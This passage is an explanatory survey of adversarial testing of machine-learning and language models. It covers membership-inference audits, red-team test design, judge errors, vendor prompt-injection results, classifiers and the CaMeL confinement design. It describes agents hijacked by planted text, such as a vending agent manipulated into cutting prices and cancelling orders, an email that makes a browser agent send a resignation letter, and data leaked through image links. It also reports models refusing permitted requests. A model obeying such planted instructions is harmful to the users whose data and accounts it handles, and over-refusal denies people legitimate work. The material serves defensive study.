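An auditor can insert made-up records, called canaries, into the training data and measure how well an attack detects them. At ε = 2, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% should find at most about 7.4% of the canaries. If it reliably finds 30%, the true ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, and the training program probably has a bug. As with tests of robustness, a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

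Canaries should be unusual, because ordinary records may leak much less than the most exposed ones. For the same reason, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) recommends attacks that set a separate threshold for each record. A team that can't run such an audit can compute the ratio of test loss to training loss. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this ratio is strongly related to LiRA's success. But the ratio is an average, so it can't identify which records are exposed.

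### Cheaper protections and their gaps

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists repetition among the known causes of memorisation, and cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Deduplication removes repeated text before training, but it may not be enough to prevent memorisation. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Memorised text made up 0.55% of the output from the ordinary version and 0.60% from the deduplicated one.

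Query limits slow down an attacker who can open more accounts, but don't stop them. Hiding probabilities blocks the most efficient ways to recover a model's last layer, although Carlini and colleagues could still recover it using only the output tokens and logit bias. Hiding probabilities also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the text of the answers. Filters can block copied passages, but Ahmed and colleagues got past some filters by changing the length of each response.

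Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in data before publication so that the data's owner can later test whether a model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues consider this test sound evidence if the owner chose the pattern at random. Watermarking can't help with data that is already public, and it detects copying only after it has happened.

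## Testing and hardening language models and agents

Attackers also try to control what a language model writes or does. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break the developer's rules. In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in something the model reads. A developer can limit the damage from an injection by, for example, removing the agent's ability to send email. That doesn't help against most jailbreaks, because the answer itself is harmful.

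Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs, sets prices and manages orders for a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that practised on a simulation of Vendy and then attacked the real one. The attacker got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

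Whether these attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injection depends on who counts as the user, which the messages themselves don't show. If the user is the customer, the attacks are jailbreaks, because a user made the agent break its operator's rules. If the user is the shop's owner, they are prompt injection, because a customer's message is untrusted material. The threat model can avoid the problem by stating what each person may do: a customer may ask for a discount, only the owner may set a price, and nobody may cancel a stranger's order. Testers can then check prices and orders against these rules, whatever they call the attack.

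### Building a test

A test needs an attacker, goals for the attacker, a judge that decides which attempts succeeded, and ordinary tasks that show whether the model is still useful. For jailbreaks, the goals are forbidden requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco) used 7,826 of them in ten categories of harm. A prompt-injection scenario needs a task from the user, something the attacker controls (such as the body of one email), and a harmful action for the attacker to aim for. Some tests also require the attack to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, because that is often all the user reads.

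The attacker can be a person, a search program or a model trained by reinforcement learning. People did best in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but newer automated attackers may have overtaken them. OpenAI copied the scenarios of a prompt-injection competition and had human testers and GPT-Red, its trained attacker, try them on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more attempts.

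Collections of old attacks are now a weak test of leading models. Franco found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and that most successful attacks adapted to the model's answers.

### Errors by the judge

Testers can often use a program to check whether a prompt injection worked, for example by checking whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. Judging a jailbreak means deciding whether the model's answer is harmful. Testers usually use another language model for this, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers.

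Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, list several problems with judging whether an attack succeeded. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it is harmless. An attacker can fool the judge as well as the model. A developer whose output filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the judge also misses the harmful answers that get past the filter. People without expert knowledge have trouble too, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

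False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10 of 1,000 attacks. The judge flags nine of the harmful answers, but also 2% of the 990 harmless ones. It therefore reports about 29 successes, of which about 20 are false. With the same judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a reported attack success rate of about 2%.

If people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, the tester can correct the figure:

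true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), or 1%. But the result is sensitive to the estimated false-alarm rate. If the tester had estimated that rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the formula would have given 0.4%.

Franco sent every apparent success to three judge models and took a majority vote. If each judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly flag only about 0.1%. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The panel also saw only the apparent successes, so it couldn't find harmful answers that the first check had missed.

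A model that refuses everything passes any jailbreak test, so testers also need to include legitimate tasks. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests and 61 that sound alarming but are allowed, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 89.0%, so a tester who looked only at refusals would have preferred Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 completed only 91.6% of the permitted requests, while Opus 5 completed 99.8%.

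### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind described how it tests Gemini against prompt injection and trains it on the attacks it finds. The scenario resembles the email assistant from earlier. The attacker controls one message that Gemini will read, and wants Gemini to send a private detail from the conversation, such as a passport number, to an outside address. Google generated many artificial conversations, so that an attack had to work on more than the one it was designed for. Three of the automated attacks work as follows:

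- In the actor-critic attack, one model writes a planted instruction, receives the probability that Gemini will obey it, and revises the text to raise that probability.
- Beam search starts with a plain request, adds random tokens, and keeps those that make the harmful action more probable.
- Tree of attacks with pruning has a model write several variations in ordinary language and develop the most promising ones. It doesn't use Gemini's probabilities.

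The first two attacks use probabilities that an outsider would not normally see. Google adapts the attacks to each defence it tests and runs them against new versions of Gemini. Several defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against adapted ones. Google also found that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure. One likely reason is that a model that follows instructions better can also follow planted ones better.

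Google then fine-tuned Gemini on scenarios that paired effective attacks with answers that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. This resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that no one can search all possible emails for the worst one within a budget. Google reports that the training made the Gemini 2.5 models significantly more resistant.

Google released neither the training data nor the model's parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the work. When it launched Gemini 3, Google described stronger resistance to attacks but gave no number, as VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026. Google has since described how it looks for new attacks on Gemini in its Workspace office products, partly through teams of human testers. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, but this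 needs independent confirmation.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for Atlas, a browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The loop has five steps:

1. The attacker writes a candidate injection.
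2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text.
4. After several rounds, the attacker submits a final version and learns from whether it works.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that fool the current version.

The record in the third step is much more useful than a pass or fail result, because some of the harmful tasks take tens or hundreds of actions. OpenAI doesn't show customers the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

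OpenAI gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. But it published no attack success rate from before or after the retraining, and no measure of how well the retrained agent performs ordinary tasks. The demonstration is good evidence that the attacker finds serious failures, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much safer the agent became.

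### GPT-Red and the problem of testing with the training attacker

OpenAI published more figures for GPT-Red in July 2026. It had trained GPT-Red together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender failed, and defenders earned one for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task, so refusing everything earned them nothing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

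A type of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the new model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports that it tested for needless refusals and that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer, but gives no figures for either.

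OpenAI's 0.05% comes from a favorable test, because GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks. Attacks from other sources succeeded more often. The security company Gray Swan, government institutes in the UK and the US, and several developers built a benchmark of indirect injections from a public competition. Anthropic ran 1,130 of these attacks and found that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, with a 20.0% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. These results don't contradict the 0.05%, because the attacks are indirect, but they are more relevant to someone whose agent reads strangers' emails.

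The same gap appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. The two measures differ, but some of the improvement probably applies only to attacks like those used in training. To address this problem for jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra's refusal rates were high.

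More attacks don't always make better training data. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain one attack repeated many times with small changes. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of a red team's work, and testers should merge near-duplicates before counting attacks or training on them.

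### What the 2026 figures can tell a buyer

Anthropic published unusually detailed results with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The table compares that model with Opus 4.8, both using extended reasoning. "Attempts" is the share of all attacks that worked, and "scenarios" counts the scenarios in which at least one attack worked. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario for coding and computer use, and ten for browser use. Probes are detectors that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it.

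| Setting | Safeguards | Opus 4.8, attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | None | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
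| Browser | Probes and action classifier | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is clearly harder to attack than Opus 4.8. Still, the attacker succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios, with a success rate of 0.56% per attempt. That attacker had been optimised against older models, so one that adapted to Opus 5 might do better. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 failed in one of 14 scenarios, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a third.

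Earlier results for computer use were much worse. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against the model Anthropic released in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which equal 11 and 8 out of 14. If Anthropic used the same scenarios in July, the number an attacker could break without safeguards fell from 11 to one in five months.

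A model's resistance to attacks in one setting is a poor predictor of its resistance in another. In the browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable, with a success rate within 15 attempts of 5.9%, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5.

Comparing companies is harder still. VentureBeat warned against comparing a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks with Anthropic's 31.5%, which came from an adaptive attacker. Even results reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's Gray Swan results and 27.0% in OpenAI's because the two companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic also tested Claude without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with them, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly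 comparable.

### Classifiers around the model

Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't require running an extra program alongside the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist attacks, and the developer has to repeat it as new attacks appear. Most companies therefore add classifiers that inspect the model's inputs or outputs.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested input and output classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests that the system refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. In a public challenge shortly afterwards, four contestants got past the classifiers on all eight levels.

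OpenAI has also added classifiers that read a model's activations, its internal values, to detect attempts to use the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI combines these classifiers with the model's own refusals and with later searches for misuse.

How much a filter disrupts users depends partly on what happens after it triggers. When a filter stops Claude Fable 5 from answering, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is less annoying than a refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never involve this fallback. Based on examples users had posted, Interconnects thought the biology and cybersecurity filters seemed quite sensitive.

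Classifiers can also protect against prompt injection. In the browser tests, Anthropic combined probes on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. An attacker has to get past both, but might do so with a message that makes a theft look like part of the user's request. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this combination, so a buyer can't tell how much legitimate work it interrupts. Detectors can interrupt a lot of it. With PIGuard, a detector described earlier, Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as without it.

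### Designs that confine untrusted text

A system can also limit what untrusted text can cause, even when nobody recognises an attack. A planted instruction might make a model write an image link with private data in its address, and the user's browser may then send that data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's output, which prevents many of these leaks. It also asks users to confirm certain actions, but a user who has approved 50 harmless requests may not read the next one.

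CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes much further. Suppose the user says, "Send Acme's latest invoice to my accountant."

1. A first model sees only this request and writes a short program. The program finds the latest message from Acme, takes the invoice from it, looks up the accountant in the user's contacts and sends the invoice there.
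2. A second model reads the message and picks out the invoice. This model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary program runs the steps and records where each value came from.
4. Before each action, it checks a policy. For example, a private document may go to an address from the user's contacts, but an address that came from an email needs the user's approval.

A planted instruction in the message can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw that instruction. In the AgentDojo tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The protection depends on policies that somebody has to write and maintain.

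CaMeL can't stop the attacker from supplying false information. If the invoice contains the wrong bank account, the second model will copy it as written and the accountant may pay it. It also doesn't suit requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

### Are these problems too vague to solve?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models may produce another decade of work with little progress. The field still hasn't solved the much simpler problem of small changes to images that fool a model, where everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. They think the problem is harder for language models in three respects.

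The first problem is defining a successful attack. "Harmful" has no formal meaning, and a jailbreak can be any text, so there is no equivalent of a perturbation budget. Someone who has downloaded a model can also change its parameters. It is also unclear which successes should count. A model that repeats a harmful paragraph supplied by the attacker has broken a rule but revealed nothing new.

These problems are also harder to solve. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps as with an image, and no loss function measures harm. Defenders mostly train on attacks they already know, without a proof or a well-understood worst case.

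Evaluation is difficult because judges are unreliable and it is hard to measure whether a general-purpose model is still useful. Companies also change their models without telling anyone, so researchers can't repeat each other's tests. In the 2026 system cards, for example, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped older prompt-injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years.

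Rando and colleagues wrote that people still find worse failures than automated attacks do. That part of their argument looks weaker now that GPT-Red has beaten human testers by a wide margin. Prompt injection is also easier to evaluate than jailbreaks, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email.

They discuss the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, since a model only has to avoid giving certain answers, and reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look innocent. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think this is progress on the average case and has barely improved the worst case. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the subject choose narrow problems with exact definitions, as image researchers did with pixel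 budgets. They also consider it worthwhile to demonstrate a vague but serious danger in a real product, if the paper states that this is its purpose.

OpenAI also doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compares to online scams. But it argues that a company can keep making attacks harder by continuously finding and patching weaknesses before outsiders find them, because it has more computing power than most attackers, full access to its models and detailed knowledge of its defences. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on outside attacks is evidence that this helps. Much work remains, though, because those attacks came from a fixed collection and an attacker who adapted to Astra might do better. Patching works only for models that the company controls, since it can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

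People who design systems around models instead assume that some attacks will succeed. Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection, thinks the labs' training has made these attacks much harder. But he still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 attempts on one system failed. By the earlier rule, 6,000 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.05%, and a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

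Rando and colleagues object that layers of safeguards are often too secret and complicated for outsiders to test properly. That is a fair criticism of many commercial filters, but not of CaMeL, whose protection doesn't depend on secrecy. Confinement also replaces the vague question of whether a model is safe with an exact one, such as whether an address from an email can reach the send command without the user's approval. There is often no such question for jailbreaks, because the model's answer is itself what the attacker wanted.

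## Adversarial testing as routine engineering work

A test is standard engineering practice when most teams building the same kind of product run it before each release, follow a shared method, and hold back a release that fails. Crash tests for cars meet this definition, but adversarial tests of machine-learning models don't yet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attack their own language models and publish some of the results, but each chooses its own attacks and pass criteria. Most other companies seem to do much less.

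The argument for making such tests routine rests on four claims:

- Models fail under deliberate attack.
- Someone has a reason to attack them and a way to do it.
- Ordinary tests miss these failures.
- Finding and fixing them costs less than leaving them in place.

Critics mostly doubt that attackers are as common as researchers assume, and that hardening a model is worth the money.

### How common testing is

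Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 had no suitable tools for securing their models. Five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow already protected the models built with them. Most of the organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and banking, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

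Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). While 82% reported knowing about machine learning, only 28.7% reported knowing about attacks on it. Some had seen evasion or poisoning attacks at work, but they worried more about conventional security problems. The researchers recruited some participants from an online community for a robustness-testing tool, so even 28.7% may be too high for the industry.

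The most direct evidence on testing comes from *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), for which Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Almost none had attacked a model before releasing it or considered doing so, and none monitored a model for attacks. Employers rarely asked for this work, and most of the material for learning it was research papers. It was often unclear whether the machine-learning team or the security team was responsible, and the two seldom talked. The researchers recruited participants through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and wanted to identify obstacles, so the study can't show how common these practices are across the industry.

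All three studies are too old to describe what companies do now that many use language models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is newer but is another small interview study. Nobody seems to have published a recent survey large enough to establish how common testing is.

### Do real attackers bother?

Researchers have broken many models in experiments, but it is less clear how often anyone attacks them for gain. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about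 phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues also object that researchers usually attack a single model, while a real attacker faces a whole system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many attempts. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the verdict is delayed, so a failed attempt reveals little. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted people's time. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that attackers never use gradients.

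Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most businesses don't need robust models. They think white-box attacks are impractical because anyone with that much access has easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a classifier could alter the patient's medical record instead. They consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company and model theft solvable by other means, which leaves evasion by attackers with little or no inside knowledge as the remaining threat. On evasion, they cite a study in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time.

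These ratings are their own judgements, and some now look too optimistic. They ask why anyone would steal a model when building one is easier, but Anthropic and three US agencies have since accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. The 250-document study suggests poisoning is easier than they assumed, although the study's researchers poisoned only their own models. None of the eight case studies includes an agent that reads strangers' messages, and an attacker needs very little access to reach such an agent.

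Attackers have also targeted deployed systems. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Mink and colleagues list three more cases, in which attackers poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files, impostors got past the face recognition of the financial company Ant Group, and Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write abuse.

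As far as anyone has reported, these attackers didn't compute gradients. Models still need testing, but this is a good reason to start with simple attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes blind changes to traffic as the most practical attack on network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see a detector's gradients or query it freely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients can use random search instead.

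The lack of recorded incidents is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a company that doesn't monitor its model won't notice or report a quiet attack. But the possibility of unseen attacks isn't evidence that attacks are common, so each company has to estimate the risk from its own threat model.

### What testing and hardening are worth

Ordinary tests measure average accuracy on typical inputs, so they missed both the backdoors in the digit classifiers and the bank's weakness to €120 frauds.

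Raff and colleagues suggest having experts review a random sample of the model's live decisions as an inexpensive extra check. If the experts review 3,000 payments and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up at most about 0.1% of payments. This assumes that they can recognise an attack. The estimate also applies only to the present, and the share could rise quickly once a fraud ring finds a pattern that works.

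Raff and colleagues also give a general formula for the earlier comparison between a robust classifier and an ordinary one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let k be the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. The two models then cost the same when

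k·p·(A − z) = (1 − p)·z.

If k is 1, this simplifies to z = A·p. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it needs an accuracy of at least 94.05%. Few adversarially trained models lose so little. A higher k can reverse the result. A company can estimate k only by working out what an attacker would gain.

The formula leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That looks too high for the standard method, since Bartoldson and colleagues counted nine times as many operations for ten-step adversarial training.

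This is an argument against making every model robust, and it hardly weakens the case for testing. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend risk assessments for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. In most of their case studies, they think a change outside the model would have been enough. The tax office, for example, could have required people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key. Cylance's malware detector was harder to protect because home users could buy it. An attacker could take it apart, find text from its list of trusted programs and add that text to malware. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable answers in that case.

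The bank can estimate what a test is worth. A ring with 2,000 stolen cards could expect about €104,000 from €600 frauds, or about €332,000 from €120 frauds. Finding and fixing the weakness that lets the smaller frauds through would save about €228,000 from this ring alone, enough to pay for months of testing. A factory that uses a classifier to sort its own photographs of worn parts may have no outside attacker. It could confirm this with a short threat model and skip adversarial testing.

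### One model through a full cycle

The bank's fraud classifier can show what routine testing involves. The figures are invented.

The bank starts with an inventory. For each model, it records what the model decides, who can influence its inputs and training data, which version is running and who is responsible for it. It also records which models use other models' outputs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at Microsoft tested deployed systems that had millions of users. The weaknesses the team found were often in the code that combined several models' outputs. If one model let an invalid input through, the models after it received data they weren't designed for.

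The bank already has a threat model for this classifier: the ring with 2,000 stolen cards. For the baseline attack, testers take 1,000 old frauds and change the amount, shop, time and device, all of which the ring could change too. They start with changes a thief might guess, then use a search program. They find the weakness to €120 payments, where the classifier approves 60%.

The bank first retrains the classifier on the €120 frauds it missed, and the approval rate for that pattern falls to 25%. The testers would conclude that the fix had worked if they repeated only their old attack, so they search for new ones and find that the retrained classifier approves 35% of €200 gift-card purchases. The bank adds these to the training data too, which reduces the rate to 15%. The table shows what the ring could expect to earn per card.

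| Fraud pattern | Before any fix | After the first fix | After the second fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 electronics | €52 | €52 | €52 |
| €120 mixed purchases | €166 | €40 | €40 |
| €200 gift cards | Not tried | €107 | €35 |

The bank needs to set its release threshold before it sees these results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the classifier achieves. Suppose a stolen card costs the ring €60. The bank could then require that every pattern the testers find earn less than €60 per card, so that the ring loses money. Evtimov and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning, which security engineers call work-factor analysis. It aims to make an attack cost more than it brings in, since preventing every attack is usually impossible. The bank should also limit how many honest payments the classifier may decline.

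The classifier appears to pass, because the measured 8% approval rate for €600 frauds would earn the ring €52 per card. But the testers measured that rate on only 1,000 cases, so the true rate could be as high as 9.7%, which would earn the ring about €64 per card. If they measured the same rate on 10,000 cases, the upper limit would be about 8.5%, or €56 per card. The bank therefore needs the larger test before it can release the model.

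After the release, the bank adds every successful attack to a regression test, a fixed set of cases that a program runs whenever the bank changes the classifier. The test catches old weaknesses that return. It can't find new ones, so the bank also schedules fresh attacks, especially after large changes. A language model needs a different kind of regression test because its output can vary from run to run. *AVISE* (2026) cites research showing that most security-testing tools for language models treat each run as a separate event. For the email assistant, testers should repeat each attack many times and track how often it succeeds.

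The bank could monitor payments for signs that the ring has found something the testers missed, such as a sudden rise in approved gift-card purchases at new addresses, or many cards declined after similar payments. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. The bank already blocks a card after one decline, but the ring has 2,000 cards, so the bank would have to recognise the same device or delivery address across several of them.

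The bank also needs to decide in advance what to do when an attack succeeds. Someone must have the authority to send certain payments to human reviewers or restore an earlier version of the classifier. The staff save the payments and model version involved so they can work out what happened. They then add the attack to the regression test and correct the threat model. The gaps Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 included a lack of response plans and forensic methods.

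### Published methods for red teams

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, sets out a similar process for generative models and agents. Its eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. For the email assistant, mapping the attack surface would mean listing everything the assistant reads and every tool it can use. In the persistence phase, testers check whether an attack lasts. If the assistant has a long-term memory, they might check whether a planted instruction still affects it a week later. The manual also calls for measurable outcomes and reproducible findings, which would help testing become standard practice, but a company still has to choose its own release threshold.

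Microsoft has published more of its experience than most companies. In January 2025, its AI red team described lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. One lesson was that testers can break a system without computing gradients. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Kumar, 2026) introduces Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Outsiders may notice harms that a company's own staff would miss, such as problems that appear only in certain languages.

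Some critics think that companies rely too much on red teams. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on technical flaws in finished models, whereas red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. A red team that questioned the email assistant's design, for example, might ask whether it needs to send mail without approval. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) warns that red teaming can become "security theater" because each company can choose its own threat models. *Organization Matters* (2025) recommends that organisations define their goals, link them to practical threat models and agree on how they will report and fix what they find. If they also set a threshold in advance, outsiders could see whether a failed test had any consequences.

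### Defences that interfere with each other

A company may need several defences at once, and one can weaken another. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests defences in combination. They began with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code. They dropped others because the code failed or the defence worked only on tabular data, and included 11 in the system. These gave about 700 combinations, which they tested on a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

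They first looked at 15 pairings of defence types that earlier researchers had discussed. In eight of them, combining the defences noticeably reduced the model's accuracy or the effectiveness of one of the defences. Adversarial training, for example, conflicted with watermarks placed in the training data to prove who owns a model. Owners make such a watermark by teaching the network unusual answers to chosen inputs, and adversarial training tends to suppress those answers.

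The stage at which a developer applies a defence also mattered. Adversarial training conflicted with a method that removes backdoors from a finished network. But when Sharma and colleagues removed suspicious examples from the data before adversarial training, both defences worked better than they did alone. In some combinations, order mattered even within one stage. Removing suspicious examples before adding a watermark generally gave better results than removing them afterwards, perhaps because watermarked examples look suspicious.

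Defences applied before or during training affected other measures in more than 95% of combinations, though some effects were improvements. These results come from one small network and one data set. The researchers also kept each defence's original settings, so careful tuning might remove some conflicts. They measured each defence with its usual test and did not design new attacks against the combinations. A team can't assume that the same pairs will conflict in its own model, but it should repeat all its tests after adding a defence, including those for threats the new defence doesn't address.

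### Vassilev's proof and the case for continuous updates

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 concerns whether a fixed set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats guardrails as a checker, a program that verifies proofs of statements about prompts. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

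1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
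3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, find the first proof that the checker accepts, and output that prompt.
4. This search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store n, and a million takes just 20 bits. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output.
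5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any such proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts of limited length.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that rejected every prompt would stop every jailbreak, so a proof that guardrails must fail would have to assume that they let ordinary requests through, which this proof doesn't do.

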